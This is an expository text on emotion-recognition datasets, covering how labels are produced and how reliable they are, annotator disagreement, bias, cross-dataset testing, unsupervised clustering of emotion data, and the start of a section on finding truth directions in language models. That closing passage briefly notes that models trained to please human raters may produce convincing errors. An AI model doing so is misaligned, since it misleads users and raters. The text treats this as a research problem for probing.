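Many older datasets label each picture with the expression the person was asked to pose. In 1996, three researchers in Japan created JAFFE (the Japanese Female Facial Expression dataset) by having ten women photograph themselves posing Ekman's six emotions and a neutral face, three or four times each. *Coding Facial Expressions with Gabor Wavelets* (Lyons, Kamachi and Gyoba, 2020) describes the resulting 219 pictures. According to *RAF-AU Database* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020), the labels in Cohn-Kanade, another early collection of posed expressions, also refer to the requested expression, which may differ from the one the person made.

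A second method assigns emotion labels by applying a rule to facial muscle movements. Coders or software record which of several dozen standard movements a face shows, and a table converts combinations of movements into emotions. In EmotioNet, a collection of a million internet images, a lowered brow with downturned lip corners counts as "sadness". Cohn-Kanade used this kind of conversion too. This method assumes that each emotion has characteristic movements, so a model's agreement with the labels can't be evidence for that assumption.

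Other researchers label an expression by the situation that prompted it. For the BP4D dataset, they gave people something unpleasant to smell and labeled the expression that followed as disgust. The Belfast dataset used people's own reports of what they had felt. Yan and colleagues think self-report may be the most reliable method, but it is hard to collect, and people may not describe their feelings accurately.

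The biggest datasets get their labels from onlookers. FER-2013 used pictures from Google image searches for 184 emotion-related keywords. People rejected the pictures that didn't fit, which left 35,887 small grey images. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) used 1,250 queries, such as "furious young lady", on three search engines in six languages, and 12 hired annotators labelled 450,000 of the faces. RAF-DB has 29,672 downloaded pictures, each labelled by about 40 people.

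Search words alone would have made poor labels. When Mollahosseini and colleagues searched for angry faces, their annotators judged 12% of the results angry and 30% happy. For fear, they judged 4% fearful and 29% happy. Happy faces were probably so common because people prefer to post cheerful pictures of themselves.

Different methods can also give the same photograph different labels. JAFFE records which emotion each person was asked to pose, and it includes ratings by Japanese students, who scored each picture for every emotion. *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021) reports that the students' highest-rated emotion matched the requested one for all of the happy pictures, 80% of the anger pictures and only 25% of the fear pictures, which they more often rated highest for surprise or disgust. If a tester used the requested emotions as the answers, a model that read the fear pictures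 as the students did would be marked wrong on three quarters of them. The labels can also depend on who rates the pictures. In a later study, 82% of Japanese participants saw anger in one of the anger poses, but only 34% of Americans did.

Yan and colleagues found a similar gap between movements and judgements. Their two coders recorded no definite muscle movement in 253 of 4,601 internet faces, though viewers had seen emotion in them. The researchers had already discarded pictures with several faces, because people sometimes voted on different faces. In one of these pictures, one person was smiling and another was sad. About 30% of people voted for happiness and 25% for sadness, which made it look like a mixed emotion.

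### How often annotators agree

Mollahosseini and colleagues could afford only one annotator per image for most of AffectNet, but two annotators independently labelled 36,000 of the images and agreed on 60.7% of them. When one annotator chose "happy", the other agreed 80% of the time, compared with 62% for anger, 61% for fear and 51% for neutral. When one chose "fear", the other chose "surprise" 15% of the time.

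Mollahosseini and colleagues used these 36,000 images as the test set, so they had to settle the disagreements. If one of the two annotators had chosen the emotion in the original search, the researchers kept that label, which settled 29.5% of the disagreements. For the rest, they picked one of the two labels at random. Chance therefore decided which label counted as correct for about 28% of the whole test set (0.393 × 0.705).

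For *Label quality in AffectNet*, Kim and Wallraven (2021) asked 13 people at Korea University to relabel 800 AffectNet pictures, 100 from each of eight categories. Just under 17% of their 10,400 votes matched the original label. Because the categories were the same size, people who voted without looking at the pictures would have matched 12.5% on average. The participants chose "neutral" and "happy" much more often than the original annotators had, and "contempt", "fear", "sad" and "disgust" much less often.

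This alarming result doesn't mean that 83% of AffectNet's labels are wrong, because Kim and Wallraven chose pictures that looked confusing. The 60.7% agreement is a much better guide to the dataset as a whole. Some of the difference may also be cultural, since the original annotators worked in Denver and the new ones in Seoul. The new participants agreed with each other much more about valence than about emotion words, and the valence ratings of any two of them had an average correlation of .87.

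Testers can learn more from datasets that keep every vote. DFEW contains 16,372 short film clips, each labeled by ten annotators. In about a quarter of the clips, no emotion received the six votes needed for a majority. In *When Models Disagree with the Majority*, Pandey, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2026) studied 11,697 clips that had a majority, and all ten annotators agreed on only 3,114 of them. They trained a version of Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes images and text, to label the clips. Its average accuracy across the seven emotions was 52% on clips where six annotators had agreed and 82% on clips where all ten had.

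Pandey and colleagues also examined the model's mistakes. If six people label a clip "neutral" and four label it "sad", the usual scoring counts "sad" as just as wrong as "angry", which nobody chose. On the clips where annotators disagreed, 69% of the model's wrong answers matched a label that at least one annotator had given. Some of these matches could be luck, since a model that often answers "sad" will sometimes match somebody. To check this, the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among clips with the same majority emotion and the same number of majority votes, and the match rate fell to 41%. Many of the model's mistakes were therefore reasonable readings of the particular clip, which scoring against a single label doesn't show.

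### What noisy labels do to a score

Suppose a large crowd splits 60–40 between "neutral" and "sad" on every picture, and each reference label comes from one randomly chosen member of the crowd. Two members will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always gives the majority answer will score 60%, and no model can do better without knowing whose answer the tester used. So a model can agree with the labels more often than people agree with each other and still score far below 100%, without being wrong about what people think.

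Kim and Wallraven give roughly 61% as the best accuracy on AffectNet in 2021, compared with more than 99% on a version of Cohn-Kanade. AffectNet's annotators agreed with each other only about 61% of the time, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the models were bad at natural faces. The comparison between models and annotators is rough, because the annotators could also choose answers such as "no face". Scores also depend on the labels. When other researchers created FER+ by having a crowd relabel the same FER-2013 pictures, the accuracy that Kim and Wallraven cite rose from 70% to 90%, though some of that gain may come from better models.

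For ratings on a scale, such as valence or arousal, the earlier formula for measurement error gives the effect of noise, with r₁ and r₂ as the reliabilities of the labels and the model:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

If the labels have a reliability of 0.6 and the model's ratings have a reliability of 0.9, the observed correlation between them will be √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73, even if both measure exactly the same thing and the true correlation is 1. A tester who didn't know the reliabilities might think the model had failed to capture almost half of the variation (1 − 0.54 = 0.46), when the whole gap was due to measurement error.

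In AffectNet, the correlation between two annotators doing the same job was .82 for valence and .57 for arousal. This correlation estimates the reliability of a single annotator, so a model with no random error of its own could reach at most √0.82 ≈ 0.91 for valence and √0.57 ≈ 0.75 for arousal. These limits may be too high, because the labelling software showed a warning whenever an annotator's valence or arousal rating fell outside the range expected for the emotion they had chosen. The warnings probably made the annotators look more consistent than they would have otherwise. Even with the warnings, *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) reports that in many cases AffectNet's emotion labels don't fit its valence and arousal ratings.

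The formula also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. A model trained on the annotators' labels may learn their mistakes. Its correlation with the labels can then exceed the limit, which would look like an excellent result.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

Averaging ratings from more annotators reduces this kind of noise. If one annotator's ratings have reliability r, the average of k annotators' ratings has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For arousal in AffectNet, using ten annotators instead of one would raise the reliability from 0.57 to about 0.93, and the highest possible correlation from 0.75 to 0.96.

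Adding annotators only gives a better estimate of what annotators think. The people in DFEW's clips are mostly actors, and an actor may not have felt angry even when all ten annotators see anger and the label is about as reliable as a label can be. Pandey and colleagues state clearly that the votes measure how annotators perceived an expression, while the person's own emotion remains unknown.

Suppose the average judgement of a huge crowd correlates .30 with what people report feeling, about what Durán and Fernández-Dols found for facial movements. A model that reproduced the crowd's judgement perfectly would also correlate .30 with reported feelings, but it would score 1.00 against the labels. The tester can detect this failure of construct validity only by collecting another kind of evidence, such as self-reports or knowledge of the situation.

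A dataset can also contain misleading patterns even when every label is correct. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, note that women are often over-represented among the faces labelled "happy". A model trained on such a dataset might learn that being a woman is a sign of happiness.

### Posed faces and racial bias

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, checked random samples from two datasets and judged that 46.5% of 381 AffectNet pictures and 35.3% of 380 RAF-DB pictures were posed. Both datasets are meant to contain faces "in the wild", as people make them in ordinary life, and Mollahosseini and colleagues filtered out popular stock-photo sites when they built AffectNet.

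Khan and Stinson had to invent most of their criteria. They counted a smile as posed if the cheeks weren't raised, and other expressions as posed if they recognised an actor, if the background was a single plain colour, or if the person looked straight at the camera under what seemed to be artificial light. The rule for smiles is doubtful. Most of the judo winners described earlier didn't smile with raised cheeks just after winning, and any who smiled without raising their cheeks would have counted as posing. Khan and Stinson also don't report how often two coders agreed, and they sampled each emotion label equally, although happy faces dominate both datasets. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but many of the pictures clearly came from films and photo shoots, which casts doubt on the description of the datasets as "in the wild".

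Khan and Stinson then took a model trained on each dataset and ran both on FairFace, a collection of faces labelled by apparent race. They examined 2,650 of the results. Of the white people's faces that the models labelled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust), 23.4% were smiling. The figure was 33% for Black, 35.2% for Indian, 35.6% for East Asian and 37.7% for Southeast Asian people. Neutral faces showed a similar pattern. Only 4% of the pictures sampled from the two training datasets showed people with the darkest skin tones.

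Khan and Stinson conclude that the models are more likely to see negative emotion in people who aren't white, even when they smile. Their results don't quite establish this, because they measured how many of the faces with negative labels were smiling, while the claim is about how many smiling faces get negative labels. If one group smiles more often in FairFace, more of its negatively labeled faces could be smiling even if the models treat smiles the same way in every group. The results are still good evidence of a problem, because obvious mistakes were more common in the negative labels for most other groups than in those for white people. Adding more annotators might not fix this, because if they share a tendency to see anger in Black faces, the labels will become more reliable but stay biased.

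### Training on one dataset and testing on another

If "anger" meant the same thing in every dataset, a model trained on one ought to do reasonably well on the rest. Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues tested this with 24 datasets in *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025). They trained two kinds of neural network five times on each dataset (240 runs in total) and tested every trained network on all 24. They measured performance with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the real cases of each emotion and raises few false alarms.

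| Training dataset | Type of picture | Score on the same dataset | Average score on the other 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaFD | Posed | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CK+ (extended Cohn-Kanade) | Posed | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| RAF-DB | Internet | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| FER-2013 | Internet | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| JAFFE | Posed | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| AffectNet | Internet | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| ElderReact | Spontaneous | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The networks trained on AffectNet did much better on unfamiliar datasets than those trained on CK+, and better there than on AffectNet itself. A researcher who saw only the third column would instead think that a network trained on CK+ could recognise emotions almost perfectly and that one trained on AffectNet was mediocre. Label noise probably explains part of the AffectNet networks' results. Random mistakes in training labels tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of pictures, but random mistakes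 in test labels lower the score of even a perfect model. AffectNet's pictures are also more varied, and the posed faces in most of the other datasets are easier to classify.

The averages don't show how well the networks would do on people who aren't posing. Only four of the 24 datasets were designed to capture spontaneous expressions, by filming people as they watched videos, and networks trained on these four scored poorly everywhere. Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that such datasets are unsuitable for recognising expressions from still images. That may be the right advice for an engineer who wants a high score, but testers have reason to be cautious, because the high scores come from the datasets in which people were asked to make the faces.

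Some of the drop between datasets must come from the labels. Gaya-Morey and colleagues had to merge categories to compare the datasets, so "annoyed" and "grumpy" became anger, and "amusement" became happiness. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) describes this as a problem throughout the field, since converting one dataset's labels into another's loses information. Nobody can tell from these scores how often a network failed to recognise an expression and how often it correctly applied a different definition of "anger".

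### The dispute over JAFFE

In *Excavating AI* (2019), Kate Crawford, who studies the politics of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen use JAFFE to illustrate what is wrong with training data. They argue that political assumptions affect every level of a dataset, from the overall scheme to the categories to the label on each picture. They find several implicit claims in JAFFE, including that emotions are visual concepts, that there are six of them plus a neutral state, and that a person's expression has a fixed relationship to her "true emotional state". They also object that a picture labelled "angry" really shows a woman mimicking an angry expression.

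Lyons replied that almost all of this was false. He and his colleagues had made JAFFE to test whether a simple mathematical model of early vision could predict which faces people find similar, not to train machines. For this they used the students' ratings instead of the pose labels. The rank correlation between the model's similarities and the students' averaged .57, or .68 when they left fear out. They never claimed that the women felt anything, and a file that comes with the pictures includes a warning that every expression is a mixture and that the label is only what the experimenters requested. They had given the women a word for each emotion and let them make whatever face they liked. They also kept nearly all the pictures, including the unconvincing ones.

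Lyons also objected that Crawford and Paglen had exhibited more than a hundred of the pictures in an art show in Milan without permission. He argued in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* that this was inconsistent with their concern for the consent of people in datasets. The journal *AI & Society*, which had reprinted Crawford and Paglen's essay, later published a *Correction* (2021) that removed a figure because of copyright and consent issues. The correction also removed the sentence about JAFFE's intended purpose.

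Lyons is right about what he and his colleagues did, and they used ratings more carefully than most later researchers. But the criticism applies to many who used JAFFE afterwards. He says it became a common benchmark for programs that classify expressions, and that by 2007 he was publicly questioning the practice and warning that classifying these pictures was not the same as recognising emotion. Gaya-Morey and colleagues, who trained networks on JAFFE in 2025, suggest that posed datasets have fewer labelling errors because the labels match what the actors intended. For JAFFE's fear pictures, that is true only if the labels are judged by what the actors intended and not by what the faces look like.

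An early case shows how quickly researchers lost track of what the labels meant. One of Lyons's collaborators trained a neural network on the JAFFE poses, compared its accuracy with how often the students' ratings matched the poses, and concluded that it had outperformed people. Lyons objected that the network had learned from the pose labels, while the students had never seen them. Pictures of the same women also appeared in both the training and test sets, and a later study found much lower accuracy on new faces.

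### Why the labels suited machine learning

Basic emotion theory came to dominate engineering even though it was always controversial. Campolo's explanation in *Labels and Emotions* is that Ekman's experiments happened to suit supervised learning. People in the experiments matched photographs of faces to a short list of words, and supervised learning also pairs each input with a label from a fixed set. Ekman's team had also made the task less ambiguous than reading faces in everyday life. For a famous 1969 study, they started with 3,000 posed photographs and kept only those that seemed to show "the pure display of a single affect".

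In return, the engineers could help psychologists automate the coding of facial movements. By the late 1970s, Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen had a system for this coding, but it took about an hour to code one minute of video, and a coder needed around 100 hours of training. In 1992, Ekman and several computer scientists, including the neural-network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski, reported to the US National Science Foundation on how to automate the work. They described a network that would take in the 900 pixels of a small picture, produce a label, and adjust itself after each mistake. They lacked a large database of labelled faces, which Cohn-Kanade and other databases later provided.

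Campolo thinks the partnership also changed what people took emotions to be. Researchers came to treat an expression as a noisy signal of a hidden cause, and a model's success at finding patterns as evidence that the patterns correspond to the emotions named in the labels. He describes this view without endorsing it. It fails because a network can learn to predict requested poses, muscle codes or strangers' guesses, and its success is evidence only that those labels are predictable. Sejnowski went further and suggested that learning without labels could extract the "underlying causes" of what we see. If that worked, it would avoid the problems with labels.

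### Consequences in law and industry

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble gives scientific reasons for the ban. Expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person, and the preamble lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as the main shortcomings of these systems. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set out in 2019. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and students.

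The ban exempts medical and safety uses. This exception makes more sense if the problem is power than if it is only scientific. A patient may benefit from being watched in a way that an employee usually doesn't, but a detector that can't recognise distress in an office won't recognise it in a hospital. Pain and tiredness don't count as emotions under the Act, so a system that detects a sleepy driver is legal. Detecting a smile doesn't count as emotion recognition unless someone uses the smile to infer an emotion. The European Commission reads the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to a program that finds anger in the wording of an email. In most other settings, such as shops, emotion recognition remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk and imposes extra duties.

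Some companies had already withdrawn their products. HireVue, which sells software for assessing recorded job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. In June 2022, Microsoft said it would stop selling software that inferred emotions from faces, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. It made an exception for tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to blind people. Onlookers' labels suit that purpose quite well, because a blind user may want to know how a face looks to other people.

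## What grouping emotion data without labels finds

Since people's emotion labels have so many problems, researchers could leave them out, as Sejnowski suggested, and let an algorithm sort the data into whatever groups it finds. If fear and anger are distinct states, recordings of frightened people might fall into one group and recordings of angry people into another.

Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, tried grouping without labels on three existing datasets: brain scans, heart measurements and ratings of film clips. Classifiers they trained with emotion labels beat chance on all three, but the groups found without labels didn't match the emotions. The result fits the constructionist view of emotion held by Barrett, one of the thirteen authors, though the team says it doesn't establish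 that view. Their 2021 *Author Correction* only restored a missing list of funders.

### Brain scans

The scans came from 16 people who listened to short scenarios meant to make them feel happiness, sadness or fear, and tried to immerse themselves in each one for nine seconds. Each emotion had 30 scenarios, some deliberately unusual, such as unpleasant kinds of happiness. Each person heard every scenario twice, for a total of 180 trials per person.

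For the labelled analysis, Azari and colleagues trained a neural network on five of a person's six scanning runs and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each run was the test once. On average, the network classified 46% of emotions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of this advantage may have come from recognising scenarios rather than emotions, if a scenario's two presentations fell in different runs.

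For the unlabelled analysis, they compressed each scan into a few numbers and fitted a Gaussian mixture model. This kind of model treats the data as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds of points, and adjusts the position and size of the clouds until the data are as probable as possible. Each cloud is a cluster. Adding clouds never makes the best fit worse, so the researchers needed a rule for when to stop. They used the Bayesian information criterion:

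BIC = p ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here n is the number of trials, p is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and L is the probability (strictly, the likelihood) that the fitted model gives to the data. The rule selects the model with the lowest BIC. With 180 trials, ln(n) is about 5.2, so each extra quantity has to raise ln(L) by at least 2.6 to be worth including. If each scan had been compressed to ten numbers, each extra cluster would need ten quantities for its centre alone, and ln(L) would have to rise by at least 26. The rule therefore tends to choose few clusters when there are few trials.

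The method chose a single cluster for eight of the 16 people, two clusters for six people and three for the other two. When it found more than one cluster, each one mixed happy, sad and fearful trials, and the clusters didn't match the scenarios' valence or arousal either. The labels still had a small role in this analysis, because the published equation lets the proportions of the clusters differ from one emotion to another.

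To check whether the model would have found emotion clusters if there had been any, Azari and colleagues made artificial scans in which each emotion activated its own randomly chosen brain regions, and added random noise. The model found the clusters. Even when the signal was only a hundredth as strong as the noise, far weaker than in published brain-imaging data, the clusters matched the labels 40% of the time, which they compared with a chance level of 33%.

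That comparison is too generous because they named each cluster after its most common emotion, and even a random group has one. If 180 trials, 60 for each emotion, fall at random into three groups of 60, the most common emotion will make up about 38% of each group on average. The check with artificial scans does show that the method can find clear categories when they exist. But those scans contained only emotion and noise, while real scans also vary with the words a person hears and how well they are concentrating.

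### Heartbeats and film clips

In the heart study, 46 people wore sensors for 14 days. When a person's heart rhythm changed markedly while they were sitting or standing still, their phone prompted them to describe their emotions in their own words. This avoids a weakness of the brain-scan data, where the experimenters decided in advance which emotion each scenario would produce.

Azari and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of a person's three most-used emotion words they had chosen, based on six measures such as the time between heartbeats and the volume of blood pumped. It was right 47% of the time. Guessing could beat 33% because people used some words more than others, so the researchers shuffled the training labels 1,000 times to see how well a classifier would do by chance. The real classifier's accuracy was in the top 5% of the results from shuffled labels. This is evidence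 of some link between heart activity and emotion words, though not necessarily a strong one.

An earlier analysis, which used the same recordings but no labels, found different numbers of clusters in different people. A typical cluster contained several of a person's emotion words, and a typical word appeared in several clusters. This was true even of three participants whose emotion words the classifier predicted correctly 74–82% of the time, who had four, five and seven clusters.

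The film ratings came from a study by Cowen and Keltner, in which 853 people each watched some of 2,185 short clips. Some participants said which of 34 emotions each clip made them feel, while others rated their feelings on 14 scales, such as pleasantness, arousal and safety. Azari and colleagues labelled each clip with the emotion most people had chosen, and kept the 908 clips with the nine most common labels. A classifier given only the 14 ratings picked the right emotion 47% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

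A mixture model found three clusters in the same ratings. One combined clips labelled adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. Three clusters can't reproduce nine categories, so Azari and colleagues are right to count this as a mismatch with the labels. But the cluster did capture something about emotion, because these six are the broadly pleasant emotions of the nine, and the others are anxiety, disgust and fear. It resembles the division into positive and negative that Iyer and colleagues found when they clustered language models' activity.

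### Why a classifier can succeed where clustering fails

An invented example shows how both results can be true of the same data. Suppose a man's heart rate rises by an average of 12 beats per minute when he is afraid and 6 when he is angry. In both cases, the rises follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 beats per minute. We record equal numbers of fearful and angry episodes.

Someone who knows the labels can put a cut-off at 9 and call everything above it fear. A fearful episode falls on the correct side unless it is more than 0.75 standard deviations below the average for fear, so the cut-off correctly classifies 77% of fearful episodes, and the same share of angry ones. But if we plot all the episodes together without labels, the plot has a single hump with its peak at 9, and nothing suggests two groups.

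When two equally common groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, their combined curve has two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. A bell curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its average and upwards farther out. If the averages are less than two standard deviations apart, the point midway between them is within one standard deviation of both. Both curves bend downwards there, so their sum has a peak instead of a dip.

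The best cut-off has an accuracy of Φ(d/(2σ)), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its average. At d = 2σ, this is Φ(1), or about 84%. A classifier trained with labels can therefore be right up to about 84% of the time on data that form a single hump.

A mixture model can sometimes detect two groups that the eye would miss, because the combined hump is slightly flatter than a true bell curve. But detecting such a small difference takes a lot of data. In the heart-rate example, two clusters would normally get a better BIC than one only after several thousand episodes. Azari and colleagues had 180 scans per person, and the heart study recorded about 123 events per person. Their data had more than one measurement per event, so these counts aren't directly comparable with the example's, but finding only one cluster is weak evidence that there is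 only one kind of state. A mixture model may also split a single population in two if its distribution is unusually flat.

A classifier can also be accurate when its labels don't mark natural groups. The distribution of adult heights has roughly one peak, so a line dividing it at the average is arbitrary. Yet if we label people "above average" or "below average", their height predicts the labels perfectly. Height predicts sex much less accurately, though men and women differ in many other ways. So a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how natural its categories are.

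### What a classifier's pattern represents

Researchers who train a classifier on brain scans or heart measurements sometimes call the pattern it learns for anger a "biomarker" of anger, as if it were present in every angry person. Barrett (2017), in *Pattern Classification Explained*, argues that the pattern is only a statistical summary. She imagines a phone app that sorts photographs into healthy food and dessert by comparing each new photograph with a summary of each group. A slice of apple pie may look little like the dessert summary, but the app will still label it dessert if it is closer to that summary than to the other one. The app will also label a photograph of a doorknob as healthy food or dessert.

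Barrett compares a classifier's summary for anger to the average American family, which has 3.14 people though no real family does. The classifier can recognise an angry person whose body matches nothing in the summary, so its success doesn't mean that it has found an essence that all cases of anger share.

This is a good argument against calling the pattern a biomarker, but not against the category itself, since families exist even though none has the average 3.14 members. She also raises a more serious problem for biomarkers, which is that different studies find different patterns for the same emotion. According to Azari and colleagues, this happens with bodily measurements even when the studies use the same methods and stimuli. It also happens with brain scans, though small samples (10 to 48 participants in the individual experiments they list) and differences in data preparation could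 explain that.

### Real categories or imposed ones

Azari and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The first is that fear, sadness and happiness are real biological categories that the measurements capture badly. A classifier trained with labels could then pick out the faint signal, while a method without labels would group the data by something stronger but irrelevant, perhaps the time of day or what people had for breakfast. The second is that each emotion word covers a varied population of states with no common pattern. A classifier could still do better than chance by using whatever the examples in a particular study happened to share, especially if the experimenters had chosen stereotypical ones.

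A study of actors shows that we can learn little about which explanation is right from a failure to find clusters. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to multimodal emotion recognition*, Fernández Carbonell and colleagues (2021) used 1,260 recordings of ten professional actors portraying 18 emotions while speaking nonsense syllables or holding an "aaa" sound. They measured the actors' facial movements and voices, and tested their classifiers on actors not in the training data. The best classifier recognised each of the 18 emotions more often than chance, with an overall score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

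Without labels, the researchers' main clustering methods mostly found two groups. The groups differed most in how much the actors raised their cheeks, which roughly separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Other methods, which drew the recordings as points on a map, placed them partly by valence and arousal. But recordings of the same actor also tended to be close together, as did recordings of actors of the same sex.

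We know that the emotion categories affected these recordings because the actors had been told which emotion to portray, yet the unlabelled methods didn't recover the categories. Fernández Carbonell and colleagues had expected this, since finding 18 emotion clusters would require emotion to explain almost all of the variation in the measurements. Any method that groups recordings by overall similarity will be affected by differences between people's faces and voices, however real the emotions are. So the mixed clusters that Azari and colleagues found are only weak evidence that the labels impose the categories.

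They give little reason to think the categories are real, either. The actors may have successfully portrayed 18 emotions because they had learned the same conventions, like the people in earlier studies who scowled when asked to look angry.

A better way to separate the two explanations is to train a classifier on some people in some situations, then test it on different people in different situations. If fear has a common biological pattern, the classifier should still work. Azari and colleagues trained and tested their brain and heart classifiers on one person at a time, so they couldn't test whether the patterns carry over to other people. They single out one earlier brain study that generalised across both people and kinds of stimulus by combining the results of many experiments. But the brain data in that study could also be used to identify which methods the experimenters had used to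 produce the emotions. Since experimenters used different methods for different emotions, some of the apparent success at identifying emotions may have come from differences between the methods.

### Twenty-seven emotions or three

In *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), Cowen and Keltner had reached a very different conclusion about the film clips, finding that they reliably produced 27 varieties of emotion, including awe, nostalgia and aesthetic appreciation. They had started with 34 emotion words, searched the internet for clips likely to evoke those emotions, and asked nine to 17 people to judge each clip.

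Their main analysis divided these people into two halves. For each half, they calculated the share of people who chose each word for each clip. Split-half canonical correlation analysis then finds a weighted combination of words in each half so that the two combinations agree as closely as possible across the clips. It goes on to find further pairs, each unrelated to the earlier ones, for as long as the halves agree more than expected by chance. Each pair counts as one dimension of emotion. They also compared the 34-word judgements with those of people who described the clips more freely, which helps show that the dimensions don't depend entirely on one list of words.

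Azari and colleagues reanalysed the 34-word judgements with a topic model, which looks for a smaller number of themes that could explain which words people choose together. No number of themes was clearly best, so they said one could conclude that the ratings have no unambiguous structure. Another possible explanation is that the 34 words can't be reduced to a few themes because most of them carry information of their own, which is close to what Cowen and Keltner had claimed.

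Azari and colleagues also report that only 41.6% of the clips produced agreement on a single emotion. But this figure is the share of clips that fell into the nine most common categories. A clip that everybody found amusing would not have counted, because amusement wasn't one of the nine.

In *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2025) asked why studies using the same clips had reached such different results. Two of these researchers, Yanting Han and Ralph Adolphs, had earlier shown the clips to new participants and found only three dimensions.

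| Analysis of the film clips | Data | How the researchers chose the number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen and Keltner | Choices from 34 emotion words | Patterns that two halves of the raters shared | 27 dimensions |
| Azari and colleagues, topic model | The same choices | How well the themes fitted the choices | No clear number |
| Azari and colleagues, principal components | The same choices | Components that explained more variation than chance | 5 dimensions |
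| Azari and colleagues, mixture model | 14 rating scales, 908 clips | BIC | 3 clusters |
| Han and Adolphs, as described by Lin and colleagues | 28 rating scales | Share of variation explained, checked on new data | 3 dimensions |

Lin and colleagues think much of the difference comes from the methods. Han and Adolphs kept the dimensions that accounted for most of the variation in people's ratings. Cowen and Keltner kept every dimension that people agreed on reliably, however little variation it explained. If only a few clips make people nostalgic, nostalgia will explain very little of the variation across 2,185 clips, even if everyone agrees on which ones do. The form of the question may also matter, because people who have to rate every clip for fear, sadness and disgust may give a very unpleasant clip a high score on all three. That would make the emotions look more alike than if people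 chose only the words that fit.

Cowen's doctoral thesis, *Mapping the passions* (2019), gives a reason for preferring the larger number. The usual methods, such as factor analysis, look for sets of words that occur together, so they will miss anger if some clips reliably make people angry without producing any other emotion on the list. Cowen calculates that valence and arousal together capture at most 30% of the variation in the emotional experiences that people report reliably. This is a good argument for keeping small dimensions when the aim is to find out which distinctions people make, though it matters less when the aim is to summarise their feelings briefly.

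Barrett and three colleagues objected that the split-half method was confirmatory because it tested how well the ratings fitted categories chosen in advance. Cowen and Keltner (2018), in *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, replied that the method is unsupervised. They are right about the algorithm, since nobody gave it a correct emotion for each clip. But the researchers had already chosen the 34 words and collected clips to match them, so the main analysis could not find more than 34 dimensions, or an emotion that no combination of those words describes.

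Cowen and Keltner also point out that a dimension isn't a cluster. They found that people's experiences were "neither simply clustered nor uniform", with gradual transitions from anxiety to fear to horror to disgust. If they are right, a clustering method should have trouble with these data, because there are few gaps between emotions for it to find. The reanalysis is therefore a much bigger problem for the view that emotions are sharply separated than for Cowen and Keltner's view.

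### What clustering cannot settle

All clustering methods depend on what counts as similar, which can't be determined from the data alone. For example, people might rate two pleasant episodes +40 and two unpleasant ones −40 on a scale from −50 to 50. In each pair, heart rate rises by 2 beats per minute in one episode and by 12 in the other. A method that compares the raw numbers will group the episodes by pleasantness, because episodes in the same pair differ by only 10, while episodes from different pairs differ by at least 80. If we record the same ratings on a scale from −5 to 5, the difference in pleasantness shrinks from 80 to 8, which is less than the difference of 10 in heart rate, so the method will group the episodes by heart rate instead.

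Putting all the measurements on a common scale helps, but the grouping still depends on which measurements are included. A study with six measures of the heart and one of pleasantness will mostly group people by their heart measurements. When Fernández Carbonell and colleagues dropped 46 of their 207 measurements because these nearly duplicated others, one of their clustering methods grouped the same recordings differently.

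No choice of scale can make up for information that nobody collected. If anger and fear differ mainly in whether a person blames someone, analyzing heartbeats alone probably won't separate them well. Azari and colleagues recommend that future studies record people's situations, goals and interpretations of events along with their bodily responses, and sample each emotion much more widely. This might produce groups closer to the human categories, but researchers would still have to decide how much weight to give each kind of information.

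Anyone looking for human concepts inside a model has to make the same decision. Without their labelled probes, Iyer and colleagues might have concluded that language models didn't distinguish fear from grief. Researchers who search without labels for a direction that represents truth in language models run a related risk of finding some other strong division instead.

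## Extracting a chosen concept without labels: the case of truth

The methods that clustered emotion data without labels found the strongest divisions, but nobody could say for certain which divisions were right. Truth is an easier test case because anyone can check a statement such as "cats are mammals". Researchers can hide the answers, search a language model's activity for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and then use the answers to measure how well it separates them.

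A model that learns to imitate people's writing may repeat their mistakes, and one that learns to please human raters may produce convincing errors. If the model still represents which statements are true, a probe might detect this in the model's activity. But a probe trained on human labels could also learn people's mistakes, so researchers have looked for ways to train probes without those labels.

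### Contrast-consistent search

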